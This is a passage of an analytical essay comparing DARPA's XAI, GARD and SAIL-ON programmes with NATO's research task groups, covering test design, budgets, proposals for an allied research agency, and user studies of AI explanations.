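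DARPA chose GARD's measures, set its targets and decided what a missed target would mean. An agency in that position can make its own programme look successful. The call promised the teams ample notice of the scenarios in each test and invited them to discuss which to use, neither of which a real attacker would do. The published account of what succeeded and failed in XAI also comes largely from insiders, since Gunning and Turek wrote it with one other author and a scientist from the Naval Research Laboratory, which evaluated the programme.

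DARPA's supporters can point to the precautions it took. It had separate teams build the defences and the testbed, and a government evaluator run the tests. It also warned bidders that the simple measure of the gap between normal accuracy and defended accuracy could be gamed by pairing a weak defence with a weak attack. Above all, it expected the testbed to be open source, so that outsiders could run stronger attacks and publish their findings. Such outside testing is a real check on the defences, but it comes too late to change the measures DARPA used to decide who kept their funding.

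Another complaint is that the method rewards good demonstrations more than understanding why something works. Gunning's schedule called XAI's first phase "Technology Demonstrations", and a team that has to show a working system every year or so will be tempted to polish the system. But XAI and GARD both paid for theory as well. XAI funded psychologists, and some of GARD's teams could work on why models are vulnerable.

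But DARPA examined the theory less closely than the software. GARD's theorists had to write publishable papers and show progress on at least one of several broad goals, but did not have to use the testbed. XAI's psychology team had to propose its own way of checking its computational model of explanation, because the government evaluator would not test it. There may be no good way to set a numerical target for understanding, in which case people who run a programme by such targets will tend to learn more about its software than about its theories.

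Allies also object that DARPA works for the United States. Relevance to American national security was the second most important criterion for judging GARD proposals. But DARPA let foreign organisations take part, subject to export controls and other laws, and expected not to restrict publication of the fundamental research. XAI's teams included researchers from universities in Amsterdam, Edinburgh, Toronto, Guelph and Delhi.

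Those researchers could influence how their teams built explanations, but their governments had no vote on what XAI should study. GARD left out military datasets, so Norway could only learn whether an attacker could fool its drone's classifier over snow by running the public testbed on its own pictures and paying for the experiment itself.

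## The case for a division of labour and the case for an allied DARPA

Some people would see Norway's position as part of a sensible division of labour, in which DARPA invents methods and NATO groups compare them and make them usable in several countries. Others would say that allies who depend on American methods need their own funded agency.

### Letting DARPA invent and allies compare

A research team can take years to develop a new method, but once the method is public, a second country can try it with much less effort. Several countries together can also find weaknesses that a single country would miss. A defence that protects a classifier on American pictures of desert roads may fail on Norwegian pictures of snow, and its developers may have no snow pictures to test it on.

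The arrangement requires DARPA to publish its work in a form that outsiders can use, as it did with GARD. According to DARPA (2021), it released the testbed with a toolbox, training materials and a dataset for comparing defences. Bruce Draper, then GARD's programme manager, compared this to cryptography, where methods have improved because anyone may try to break them.

The best evidence that NATO groups build on DARPA's work is the robustness paper that de Marchi and colleagues wrote for IST-169. It drew on SAIL-ON, a DARPA programme on how AI systems cope with situations they were not prepared for. One of the paper's ten authors, Douglas Lange, worked for the US Navy's information warfare centre in San Diego. The paper won the Best Paper Award at a NATO symposium on AI in hybrid military operations.

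### How SAIL-ON tests a response to surprise

DARPA's SAIL-ON programme (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty) deals with agents, which are programs that choose actions in pursuit of a goal. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) explains that DARPA's 2019 call defined novelty as something that violates an assumption, written or unwritten, in the agent's model of the world. DARPA wanted a way to measure novelty, agents that could handle it, and tests of those agents in several settings.

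*Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023), which Lange co-wrote, gives a military example. In a simulation, an agent flies a fighter jet that has to destroy an ammunition store while avoiding two missile launchers. It succeeds as long as the missiles' range stays the same. When the range increases, the missiles shoot the jet down, and the agent keeps losing aircraft because it does not recognise that anything has changed.

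An agent could do better if it had four elements:

- **Performance** carries out the task, in this case by choosing a route and flying it.
- **Monitoring** compares what happens with what the agent's model predicted. It should react when a missile hits the jet at a distance the model treats as safe.
- **Diagnosis** looks for the cause. The missiles may now fly further, or there may be a third launcher.
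- **Repair** changes the model to fit the diagnosis, for instance by raising the assumed range, so that the agent plans a wider detour.

A wrong diagnosis can make the repair useless. If the agent mistakenly infers a hidden third launcher, it may avoid one patch of ground and fly back into range of the first two. Repair also creates a problem for assurance, because the agent keeps flying with a model that the officer who approved the agent has never seen. A runtime monitor can instead hand control to a human when conditions change.

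SAIL-ON's researchers sorted novelties into eight levels: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events. For the fighter jet, a new object might be a civilian town near the target, and a new interaction might be a broken sensor that sends false data. A change of goal might be a launcher's crew switching from guarding the store to hunting the jet. Higher levels are more complex, but Chadwick and colleagues warn that they are not necessarily harder for an agent to detect or handle.

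To test the agent, the researchers run a series of simulated battles and introduce the novelty after a set number of them. The earlier battles show how well the agent does in familiar conditions. They include ordinary variation, such as launchers in slightly different places, so an agent that treats every small difference as a novelty will do badly. The researchers can also vary the difficulty. In one design, the missiles' range averages 50 kilometres at the easy level, 55 at the medium and 60 at the hard, with random variation around each average, but the researchers were still testing with fixed values when they described it.

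SAIL-ON also used board games. According to *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025), the evaluators kept the novelties secret and released only small sets between rounds to help the teams improve. In GARD, by contrast, DARPA promised the teams ample notice of the test scenarios. The SAIL-ON evaluators recorded how much an agent's win rate changed after a novelty was introduced. The agent also had to signal when it was confident that something had changed, which showed whether it had noticed and how quickly.

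*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports one team's results for Monopoly. An evaluator with separate DARPA funding ran trials of 100 games, each against three standard opponents. The evaluator introduced a change during one game and kept it for the rest of the trial. The table gives four of the ten conditions.

| Change to the game | Agent's detection accuracy | Agent's win rate | Best rival team's win rate |
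|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76% | 64% |
| New class of thing, hard | 48% | 29% | 43% |
| Changed attribute, medium | 90% | 94% | 69% |
| Changed representation, hard | 32% | 82% | 68% |

The agent handled some kinds of change much better than others, and detecting a change did not guarantee that it coped. It detected the hard change of representation only 32 per cent of the time, yet won more often than in the unchanged game. It detected the hard new class more often, but its win rate fell by more than half, to below the best rival's. Some changes probably make the game easier or hardly affect play, so an agent can win without understanding what changed.

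A weakness in the scoring for the fighter jet is that an agent could earn full marks by luck. It gets 1 point for destroying the target without losses, half a point for giving up without losses, and nothing if it fails. Chadwick and colleagues treat a full score as a sign that the agent detected the novelty and worked out what it was, but the agent's usual route might, for example, just happen to stay outside the longer range. The researchers planned to add separate measures of how often an agent detected a novelty and how many battles it needed to do so.

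### The planned experiment with a British game

There was also a plan to use this kind of test in a joint experiment connecting GNOME, an American platform that SAIL-ON used to introduce novelty into board games, to "Hunting of the Plark", a British game about anti-submarine warfare. The experiment could have shown whether a method for testing agents on Monopoly also worked on another country's military game. Supporters of a division of labour want NATO groups to do this sort of work.

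The British game was suitable for this. The company Montvieux had built an AI testbed around it for a hackathon at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The testbed was also meant for longer research into how well agents generalise, co-operate and deceive, according to the software's catalogue entry on Ecosyste.ms, *alan-turing-institute / plark_ai_public*.

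It is unclear whether the experiment took place, and no result seems to have been published. A US Navy news story, *Ultimate Game of Chess* (2021), describes how Lange's team worked with British and Australian colleagues to train agents to play games of this kind, but does not mention GNOME or any test with novelty. By 2023, Lange and his co-authors were using the fighter-jet scenario for their SAIL-ON work, and their paper does not mention the Plark.

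The Navy story also casts doubt on how much NATO had to do with the exchange. Lange's team worked with the British and Australians through The Technical Cooperation Program, a research partnership between three NATO members (Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States) and two non-members (Australia and New Zealand). The team then helped set up another project, which Lange co-led, with the same two allies under the Coalition Warfare Program, a Pentagon scheme for joint research.

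Foreign scientists could also contribute to SAIL-ON directly. A team from the Australian National University, led by Jochen Renz, helped develop its eight levels of novelty.

NATO's work and DARPA's overlapped, but much of the evidence for this concerns one person. Lange helped to write the NATO paper, worked on SAIL-ON and led the coalition project. His career shows that a scientist can carry ideas between the two institutions, but not that they have an arrangement for doing so or that the exchange would continue if he changed jobs.

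The researchers could discuss the British and Australian games openly because the games' owners allowed wide distribution, but the games only vaguely resembled military decisions. The coalition project was supposed to provide a secure setting for more realistic games. A NATO group may also have to choose between openness and realism, because the tests that are easiest for nations to share may be the least useful for predicting how a system would behave in war.

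Even so, each ally could give DARPA's researchers a record they lack of the surprises it has met in its own operations. Chadwick and colleagues introduce the problem of novelty with examples from NATO's 1999 air campaign against Serbia. Serbian air defences forced allied aircraft to fly higher than planned, which made targets harder to find, and Serbian missile crews unexpectedly limited their radar emissions. A task group could collect the allies' records and turn such surprises into test novelties without inventing a new kind of agent, but it would have to keep them from the teams whose agents it wanted to test.

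The division of labour can work only if DARPA keeps publishing its methods, as it did in GARD, and keeps choosing problems that its allies share. The NATO groups would also need enough staff time, data and computing to run comparisons. This is the weakest part of the case, because a task group has no money to pay for them. The strongest objection is that neither side is responsible for connecting DARPA's work with NATO's. DARPA's teams finish on a fixed date, whether or not a NATO group has formed to take up their work. By the time a group is ready to test a method, the people who understand it best may be working on something else.

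### The case for an allied agency

European leaders have proposed their own versions of DARPA for years. In 2017 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, called for a European agency for disruptive innovation on the American model. In 2020 an expert group appointed by NATO's Secretary General suggested that the allies consider a North Atlantic equivalent. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, recommended a similar agency for the European Union in his 2024 report on competitiveness.

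The arguments for a DARPA-style agency were mostly about technology in general. Draghi thought Europe had plenty of good researchers but spread its public money across too many national programmes and spent too little on risky new ideas. For trustworthy military AI, the most persuasive argument is that the allies could choose which problems to study. The managers of DARPA's GARD programme had no duty to find out whether a classifier could withstand attack when used over snow. An allied programme manager could pay four teams to work on that and a fifth to test the results.

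An allied agency would also train people. A country that only downloads American software may have nobody who knows it well enough to repair it or spot its flaws, and DARPA can stop supporting a tool whenever its priorities change. Researchers who have spent four years building defences could advise their own armed forces for much longer. DARPA could not easily give its allies this expertise even if it published everything.

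Several newer bodies already do parts of DARPA's work. NATO's Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA) helps start-ups adapt their technology for military use. The NATO Innovation Fund invests in young companies, and the European Defence Fund pays for joint research and development within the EU. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) based its way of running programmes partly on DARPA's.

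| Body | What it pays for | What it shares with DARPA | Main difference from DARPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIANA | Grants, training and access to test centres for companies | Sets problems and selects winners by competition | Helps companies adapt products instead of funding years of research |
| NATO Innovation Fund | Stakes in companies and in other investment funds | Takes risks on young technologies | Invests for a financial return and commissions no research |
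| European Defence Fund | Research and development by international consortia | Pays teams to work on military problems | Officials and governments agree the topics, and a project normally needs partners from at least three countries |
| ARIA | Research programmes and smaller exploratory projects | Programme directors design programmes and choose whom to fund | Belongs to one country and has no defence ministry as its main customer |

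DIANA's name and purpose make it look the most like an allied DARPA, but its grants are much smaller. In its first competition, in 2023, a company could receive €100,000, and up to €300,000 more if it reached the second stage. DARPA expected a single XAI team to cost at least $800,000 a year. A DIANA grant might help a company adapt a monitoring tool for military drones, but it would not fund four years of laboratory research into why classifiers fail.

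That first competition covered energy resilience, secure information sharing, and sensing and surveillance. None of these topics was specifically about trustworthy AI, though a company with a product for checking AI could try to fit it under one of them. The NATO Innovation Fund, with about €1 billion from 24 allies, is even less suited to the problem. The United States is not an investor, so the other allies do have a fund of their own, but an investor who needs a return has little more reason than a seller to pay for robustness that customers cannot see.

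The European Defence Fund has paid for research on trustworthy military AI, including FaRADAI, a project on robust defence AI that can learn from small amounts of data. For a 2022 challenge on AI for human language, the fund also copied one of DARPA's better ideas by inviting separate applications from teams that wanted to compete and teams that wanted to organise the tests. It could do the same for vehicle classifiers. Norway can take part because it is associated with the fund, but Britain and Turkey are outside it.

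ARIA has gone furthest in giving individual directors control over programmes. Its Safeguarded AI programme, launched with £59 million, is developing ways to prove mathematically that an AI system will stay within set limits. This work is close to assurance, but ARIA planned it for civilian uses, such as running electricity networks. A proof about a power grid would not show whether a drone can recognise a tank, although some of the methods might apply to military systems.

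None of the four bodies combines work on military problems, multi-year research, independent testing and a manager who can move money between teams. A new agency would be worth its cost only if the allies had important problems that DARPA neglects and that these bodies could not take on with modest changes. It would also need armed forces willing to test the results, or its reports could go unused, as a task group's can.

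The strongest objection is that governments might not let such an agency work like DARPA. A DARPA manager can send most of a programme's money to one American state if the best teams are there. A government that pays into an allied fund will usually want some of the money to reach its own companies and universities. The European Defence Fund already limits who can work together by requiring partners from several countries. If every contributor also wanted a say over topics and teams, the manager would have little freedom in spending the budget.

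A few countries might avoid this by agreeing in advance to fund the best proposals wherever they came from. They would have to accept that in some years their own researchers would win nothing.

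## What each side spends

The published totals are a poor guide to what NATO and DARPA spend on trustworthy military AI. NATO's Science and Technology Organization (STO) spent €45.2 million in 2024, according to NATO's *IBAN Audit Report on the 2024 Financial Statements* (2025). DARPA had $403.4 million for basic research alone in fiscal year 2018, according to its *Defense Research Sciences* (2019). On these figures, a single DARPA budget line is about nine times the STO's total spending. But most of the STO's money goes to a maritime centre with two research ships, and DARPA's line also pays for work on electronics, new materials and the detection of dangerous bacteria.

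A fairer comparison is between a NATO task group and a DARPA programme or one of its teams. This takes several steps, because NATO's accounts leave out most of a task group's costs and DARPA's budget lines cover far more than one programme.

### What NATO pays for

The STO's three bodies get their money from different places.

| STO body | Expenses, 2023 | Expenses, 2024 | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
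| Maritime research centre | €28.6m | €32.8m | Customers |
| Collaboration Support Office (CSO) | €8.0m | €10.0m | NATO members, through a common budget |
| Office of the Chief Scientist | €4.9m | €6.9m | NATO members, through a common budget |
| Payments between the three | −€3.0m | −€4.4m | |
| **Total, allowing for rounding** | **€38.5m** | **€45.2m** | |

The maritime centre earned over €36 million in 2024 from work such as sonar trials and an Arctic expedition. Its main customer seems to be Allied Command Transformation, a NATO headquarters that works on future military capabilities. About €4.4 million of its income came from the STO's other two bodies, which the accountants subtracted from the total to avoid counting it twice. The centre employs its own researchers and sells their work, so its budget does not indicate what a task group costs.

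The CSO, which supports the task groups, spent €5.7 million of its €10.0 million on its own staff in 2024.

An older budget shows how little was left for the groups. For 2021, the NATO Science and Technology Organization projected that the CSO would need €6.37 million. Staff would take €3.65 million of this, buildings and computer systems €0.91 million, publications €0.25 million, and operations and support €0.3 million. The remaining €1.26 million was for the collaborative programme, which had 298 activities:

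€1,260,000 ÷ 298 ≈ €4,200 per activity

At €1,500 a trip, that would send about three people to one meeting abroad.

The figure is an average, so any particular task group may have received more or less. The 298 activities included 213 task groups, as well as symposia, lecture series and workshops lasting two or three days. A lecture series that visits three countries may well need more of NATO's money than a study whose members pay their own costs. If the 47 exploratory teams drew on the same money, the average falls to about €3,700. The figure also comes from the budget for a year when the pandemic kept many groups at home, so the CSO may not have spent it all. However, it excludes the money NATO sets aside for taking part with partner countries, which comes from a separate budget.

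The CSO's staff, offices and publications also support the activities. Dividing its whole 2021 budget by the 298 activities gives about €21,000 each, which is a better estimate of what NATO pays to support one for a year.

By 2024 the CSO was spending over 50% more than it had projected for 2021, but its accounts do not list spending on the collaborative programme separately. The CSO spent €4.2 million on everything except staff, depreciation and bank charges. If all of that had gone to the programme, and the programme had 300 activities, each would have received about €14,000. The real figure must be lower, because the €4.2 million also covered things like computer systems and office upkeep.

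### What the nations supply themselves

The experts in a task group stay on their own employers' payrolls, so their salaries do not appear in NATO's accounts. The STO also does not assign a monetary value to the help it receives directly. According to NATO, the accounts leave out the military staff whom nations lend to the STO's three bodies, including the Italian sailors who crew the two research ships. Host countries provide the STO's premises free or for a nominal charge.

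The same accounts can help with an estimate, because they show what a NATO employee costs. The STO spent €23.0 million on personnel in 2024 and had 189 civilian staff at the end of the year, which is about €120,000 each, including pensions, insurance and some consultants. National laboratories may pay more or less, and the figure leaves out the cost of their buildings and equipment.

Suppose eight nations join the Norwegian engineer's study of vehicle classifiers in snow. Each lends one expert for a day a week, or a fifth of a post, for three years:

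8 nations × 0.2 of a post × 3 years × €120,000 = €576,000

This comes to €192,000 a year, about 45 times the €4,200 that NATO's programme budget provides on average. If each expert also made two trips a year at €1,500, travel would add €24,000 a year, more than five times that average.

All of these inputs except the cost of a post are assumptions. The share of a post is the hardest to estimate, since experts may do most of the work in the two weeks before a meeting and hardly any for months afterwards. The staff cost would be €96,000 a year if each expert spent half a day a week on the work, and €480,000 if each spent half their time on it.

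Groups also vary a lot in size. NATO STO's *Collaborative Programme of Work 2023* describes a team of 53 scientists and engineers who spent three years on a computer model of how military vehicles move over different types of ground. If each member worked on it one day a week, their time would have cost about €3.8 million.

NATO has its own estimate of what the nations contribute. In the 2023 programme, Størdal, the CSO's director, wrote that more than 300 activities had a "cumulative value of around 300M euros", or roughly €1 million each. He did not explain the calculation or say whether the total covered one year or the whole life of the activities.

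The size of the network offers a rough check on whether the €300 million covers one year or several. NATO STO put the network at about 5,000 people, so the total is €60,000 per person, or half the yearly cost of a post. If it covers one year and consists mainly of staff time, the average member would have to spend half of every week on STO work, which is hard to believe of people who mostly have other jobs. Spread over three years, it would need less than a day a week from each member, which is much more plausible. But the estimate might also include field trials, vehicles or access to test ranges, and €300 million a year would then be possible with far less staff time. The average activity could therefore be worth between about €330,000 and €1 million a year.

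The value of a contribution can also differ from its cost. The Norwegian laboratory was going to run its winter trial anyway, so joining the group cost it only the engineer's extra hours and her travel, though it could reasonably say that it contributed a €200,000 trial. The cost of joining is the more useful figure for a comparison with DARPA, because DARPA's budgets also record the cost of the work rather than the value of its results.

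### Reading a DARPA budget

DARPA's funding appears in the Defense Department's budget books under programme elements, which are large budget lines that cover many programmes. The figure for a given year changes during the budget process, so two people can correctly quote different amounts for the same line.

The basic-research line shows how this happens. For fiscal year 2018, Congress cut $14.5 million from the President's request of $432.3 million, leaving an appropriation of about $417.8 million. Then $11.8 million went to schemes that reserve research money for small businesses, and the Pentagon moved $2.6 million elsewhere. That left DARPA with the $403.4 million quoted earlier, almost 7 per cent less than the request. DARPA could commit this money to research, but the teams might receive some of it only in later years.

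The final figure can be higher or lower than the request. DARPA's applied research on information and communications technology has its own budget line. DARPA's *Information & Communications Technology* (2017) gives the request for fiscal year 2018 as $392.8 million, and the 2018 edition gives the request for fiscal year 2019 as $395.3 million. The 2019 edition lists $379.6 million for fiscal year 2018 and $405.0 million for fiscal year 2019.

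In fiscal year 2019, Congress took $14.5 million from the basic-research line in general cuts and added $15 million for AI, so funding for AI rose while the total barely changed. That addition alone was more than the CSO spent in all of 2024.

NATO's budgets have similar gaps between the amount authorised and the amount spent. In 2024 the CSO spent €9.5 million of its €10.7 million budget for the year, carried €0.7 million forward to pay for work that contractors had not finished, and let €0.5 million lapse. The €10.0 million in the accounts is higher than the €9.5 million because it also includes money the CSO spent from earlier years' budgets and depreciation on its equipment.

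### From a budget line to a programme

None of these totals is the cost of XAI, GARD or Assured Autonomy. The basic-research line includes a project on mathematics and computer science, which had $174.7 million in fiscal year 2018, and AI is only one of the subjects DARPA lists for it. The project is divided into programmes, two of which give an idea of the usual scale. Synergistic Discovery and Design, which develops ways to use experimental data to design things like proteins, had $19.0 million in fiscal year 2018. World Modelers, which builds models to warn of food and water shortages, had $15.6 million.

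For XAI, the best starting point is Gunning's estimate of $800,000 to $2 million a year for each of the eleven teams building explainable systems:

11 × $0.8 million = $8.8 million a year

11 × $2 million = $22 million a year

Over the planned four years, the teams would have cost between $35 million and $88 million, which is close to what one would expect from the two neighbouring programmes. This is an estimate of what DARPA intended to pay, and the final awards may have differed. It leaves out the psychology team, the Naval Research Laboratory's evaluation, and the salaries of DARPA staff.

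A single contract is a poor guide to a DARPA programme's total cost. An XAI team at the top of the funding range would have received $8 million over four years, but that figure excludes the other ten teams. A contract's announced value can also exceed what DARPA spends on it, because it may include options for later phases that DARPA never uses.

The same method does not work for GARD or Assured Autonomy, because XAI's prices were for building systems that explain themselves. There is no good reason to think that a team defending classifiers against attack, or verifying the software of an uncrewed aircraft, would need the same amount. Both programmes may well have cost about as much as other DARPA programmes, but that would be a guess based on what the agency usually spends.

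### The two compared

The table converts the estimates to yearly amounts. It lists euro and dollar amounts separately because they come from different years, and the differences are too large for the exchange rate to matter much.

| What the money pays for | Cost per year | Where the figure comes from | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO programme money for an average activity | €4,200 | Budget for 2021 | Mixes three-year studies with short meetings |
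| All CSO support for an average activity | €21,000 | Budget for 2021 | Assumes every activity needs the same support |
| Experts' time in an eight-nation task group | €192,000 | Worked example | Could be half or more than double, depending on the hours each expert gives |
| Everything that goes into an average STO activity | €330,000 to €1 million | NATO's estimate of total value | NATO gives neither the period nor the method |
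| One XAI team | $800,000 to $2 million | DARPA's plan | The awards may have differed |
| XAI's eleven teams | $8.8 million to $22 million | DARPA's plan multiplied by the number of teams | Leaves out psychology, evaluation and DARPA's staff |

One XAI team probably cost four to ten times as much as the task group in the example, and the eleven teams together roughly 45 to 115 times as much. A very large task group could cost as much as one XAI team. If the 53 people who worked on vehicle mobility each gave a day a week, they would have used about €1.3 million of staff time a year.

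One could also compare XAI with all of the STO's AI work. The 2021 programme had 19 activities with AI or machine learning in their titles. If each had cost as much as the worked example, the total would have been about €3.6 million a year, less than half the lowest estimate for XAI. That assumption is generous to NATO, because some of the 19 were only short meetings. NATO's own estimate of value gives a total of between about €6 million and €19 million, and the upper end is well within the range for XAI. The allies therefore probably put less into AI through the STO than DARPA put into XAI, though this is not certain, and XAI was only one of DARPA's AI programmes.

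The extra money most obviously buys staff time. Eight experts working one day a week amount to 1.6 full-time staff. At the same cost per post, an XAI team could have employed between six and sixteen people, ignoring overheads and the exchange rate. A group with 1.6 full-time staff can read the published research, compare notes and write a report. It would struggle to build a new system, test it with volunteers, fix the problems and repeat the experiment, which is the sort of work XAI paid for. DARPA also had the money to try eleven approaches at once, which no task group could afford.

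The difference in spending does not explain why NATO and DARPA chose the problems they did. The allies' defence ministries spend far more than XAI cost, and they could have given the snow study eight full-time researchers. They lend experts for only part of the week because the STO's way of working requires no more than that. The small budgets are therefore partly a result of how NATO organises research, which makes it very hard to separate the effect of money from the effect of organisation. Separating them would require a task group with a DARPA-sized budget, or a DARPA programme that relied on borrowed staff.

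The low price of a NATO task group excludes the cost of the knowledge its members bring, which others have already paid for, so it can overstate NATO's efficiency. For example, the IST-169 paper on robustness drew on SAIL-ON, a DARPA programme, so American taxpayers had already covered part of its cost.

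## Whether explanations help the people who use them

The XAI programme tested its explanations on about 12,700 people, according to Turek's briefing slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*. Participants generally preferred systems that explained their decisions. Whether the explanations helped people understand the systems or make better decisions depended on the task, the kind of explanation and how much of it they had to take in.

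### How XAI planned to test an explanation

DARPA intended the explanations for analysts who decide which of a classifier's finds to report and for operators who decide which tasks to give an uncrewed aircraft next. Gunning and Aha count five teams that worked only on data analysis, three only on autonomy and three on both. Each team had to build an explainable model and an interface to present the explanations.

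The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition led the separate team on psychology. The team published a review of earlier research on what makes a good explanation, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), and worked out how the other teams could measure the quality of their explanations. It said that a good explanation should satisfy the user and improve their mental model, meaning their idea of how the system works. A better mental model should then help the user do the task better and learn when to trust the system.

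An explanation can fail to help at any of these steps, so the psychologists wanted to measure each one. An analyst may like a highlighted picture but learn nothing from it, or she may learn exactly how the classifier works and still write no better reports.

The Naval Research Laboratory, XAI's evaluator, asked for four versions of each test. People would use the new system with full explanations, with partial explanations and with none, as well as a conventional system that could not give explanations. Comparing the new system with and without explanations isolates the effect of the explanations. Comparing it with the conventional system shows whether making the software explainable reduced its accuracy.

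In the first phase, however, the laboratory supplied only a template and the teams ran their own experiments, so the early results are less independent than one might expect with a government evaluator.

### Five ways to explain one label

Suppose the drone's classifier labels a truck parked in mud as a "tank" with 93 per cent confidence. Software can explain this mistake to the analyst in several ways.

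A saliency map shows which parts of the picture influenced the label most. One way to make a map is to hide a region of the picture, run the classifier again and see how far its confidence falls:

importance of a region = confidence with the region visible − confidence with it hidden

If hiding the mud cuts the classifier's confidence from 0.93 to 0.35, the mud's importance is 0.58. If hiding the truck's wheels cuts it only to 0.90, their importance is 0.03. The software repeats this for every region and colours the most important ones brightly. The analyst can see that the mud mattered, but a map cannot show which property of a region mattered. If the bright patch had covered the vehicle, she would not know whether the classifier had responded to its shape or its colour.

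Network dissection names the small units inside a neural network classifier after the patterns they respond to most strongly. Researchers show the network pictures in which people have outlined objects and materials, and find the outlines that best match the areas where each unit responds. A unit that responds mainly to mud is named "mud". If that unit contributed heavily to a label, the software can include mud in a written explanation of the label. Raytheon BBN's team in XAI used named units in this way, and Gunning and Aha give the example of a system that labels an object a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars. The names are approximate, since a unit called "mud" may also respond to ploughed fields.

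The designers of an inherently interpretable model make its reasoning readable from the start. The drone's software might first look for parts such as tracks, wheels and a turret, then apply a written rule that a vehicle with tracks and a turret is a tank. The analyst could follow the rule and notice that the software had mistaken ruts in the mud for tracks. She still could not tell why it had made that mistake, because the software would probably use a neural network to detect the parts.

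An example-based explanation shows the analyst some of the pictures from which the classifier learned. For the truck, it might show two tanks in mud and two trucks on tarmac, and she might spot the pattern herself. Rutgers University's team chose its examples by a method called Bayesian Teaching, which uses a second model as a stand-in for the human learner. Write *x* for the picture, *ŷ* for the classifier's label and *E* for a possible set of examples. The chance of choosing a set is then

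*P*(*E*) ∝ *L*(*ŷ* | *x*, *E*)

where *L* is the probability that the stand-in, after seeing those examples, would give the picture the same label as the classifier. The method therefore favours examples that lead a learner to the classifier's answer, even when that answer is wrong.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the label. If the software replaces the mud in an image labelled "tank" with tarmac and the label becomes "truck", the analyst learns that the label depended on the mud. Charles River Analytics ran similar experiments for XAI, adding and removing concepts that a person would recognise and building a causal model of the effects. The choice of change matters because the smallest change that alters a label may be a faint pattern of noise, known as an adversarial example, from which the analyst would learn nothing about tanks.

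### What happened when people used them

The Rutgers researchers tested whether their explanations helped people predict a classifier's answers (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021, *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*). They showed people a picture and two possible labels, such as "barn" and "flagpole", and asked which one the classifier would choose. One group of 76 saw no explanations, while another group of 66 saw saliency maps and examples chosen by Bayesian Teaching.

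People without explanations tended to assume that the classifier would label a picture as they would. Explanations weakened that assumption, which helped people foresee the classifier's mistakes but made them slightly worse at predicting its correct answers.

| Share of answers that people predicted correctly | No explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|
| When the classifier was right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
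| When the classifier was wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| Overall, in the experiment | 49.8% | 55.0% |
| Overall, if the classifier had been right 95% of the time (calculated) | 82.6% | 77.2% |

Given the last row, the gain in the overall score depends on how often the classifier is wrong. In the experiment, it was wrong twice as often as it was right, so helping people foresee its mistakes raised the score. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate one, the explanations would lower the score once the classifier was right more than about 64 per cent of the time, and by about five points at 95 per cent. An armed force might accept a lower score, because overlooking a mislabelled school bus is much worse than double-checking a correctly labelled tank. But even with full explanations, people failed to foresee more than half of the mistakes.

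Oregon State University's team, which worked on autonomy, asked 124 people with no training in AI to study a program that controlled a tank in a simple strategy game (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*). At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which of four areas the tank would attack, then saw what it did. One group also saw saliency maps, another saw "reward bars", a third saw both, and a control group saw neither.

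Reward bars break down the score that the program expects from an action. The program has a separate forecast for each type of reward, such as damage to enemy forts or harm to friendly ones, and adds them up:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *Q_c*(*s*, *a*), summed over each type of reward *c*

Here *s* is the situation and *a* is the action. Suppose the predicted score for attacking one fort is 120 points for damage to the enemy and −30 for harm to friends, a total of 90. For another fort the scores are 80 and −5, a total of 75. The program attacks the first. A user who saw only the totals would not know that this choice carried more risk to the program's own side.

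At the end of the session, everyone described how the program made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. Only the people who saw both kinds of explanation scored clearly better than the control group. The reward bars also showed that the program wrongly predicted it would lose points for hitting friendly units even when it was attacking enemies. All eight people who noticed this flaw had seen the bars.

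The predictions were much less encouraging. When the program did something counter-intuitive, every group could do worse than random guessing. At three of the decisions, the people who saw everything made the worst predictions and the control group made the best. Some of those who saw everything said the amount of information confused them, and their group accounted for 17 of the 27 times someone ran out of time.

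The team then tried changing what people did with the explanations. In *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues adapted the after-action review, which the US Army devised in the 1970s to help soldiers learn from exercises. The user says what the program ought to do next, watches what it does, explains why it did that, and writes down what they have learned. In an experiment on a more complicated game, people looked for ten known flaws in a program's reasoning. Everybody had the same explanations, but those who followed the review reported 13.2 problems on average, against 6.3 for the others. They also found more of the real flaws, and a larger share of their reports was correct.

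This is probably the most useful result for an armed force, because it suggests that training and procedure can matter as much as the software. It is also unusually easy for NATO to build on. XAI tested many of its explanations on students and online volunteers, whereas the nations in a task group employ analysts and operators. Using existing methods, a group could give the same explanations to officers from several countries, with and without the review.

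Turek's slides report similar lessons from the programme as a whole. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need help, and they were most valuable when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual. The effort of interpreting an explanation could also make people perform worse. These are the programme's own conclusions, and the slides do not give the size of the effects. About 85 per cent of the participants did the experiments unsupervised, for example on a website that pays people for small online tasks.

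In one study described in the slides, Rutgers worked with GE Healthcare to give radiologists examples explaining how an algorithm recognised a collapsed lung. The radiologists could then predict the algorithm's answer better than they could tell whether the patient had the condition. What they learned about the software would help them check it, but the result is not evidence that their patients would get better diagnoses.

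### Trust that the explanation has not earned

An explanation can also make people trust a system more than they should. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of experiments, describes several studies in which explanations raised trust even though they were random or contained no information. People seem to treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. The survey also reports that explanations made even data scientists too ready to believe that a model was fit for use.

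AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) reports a similar result from an experiment in which people matched academic papers with suitable peer reviewers. Highlighting the supposedly relevant text made them more confident but made their decisions worse. If the same happened with the drone, an analyst might report the muddy truck as a tank more confidently than if the screen had shown only the label.

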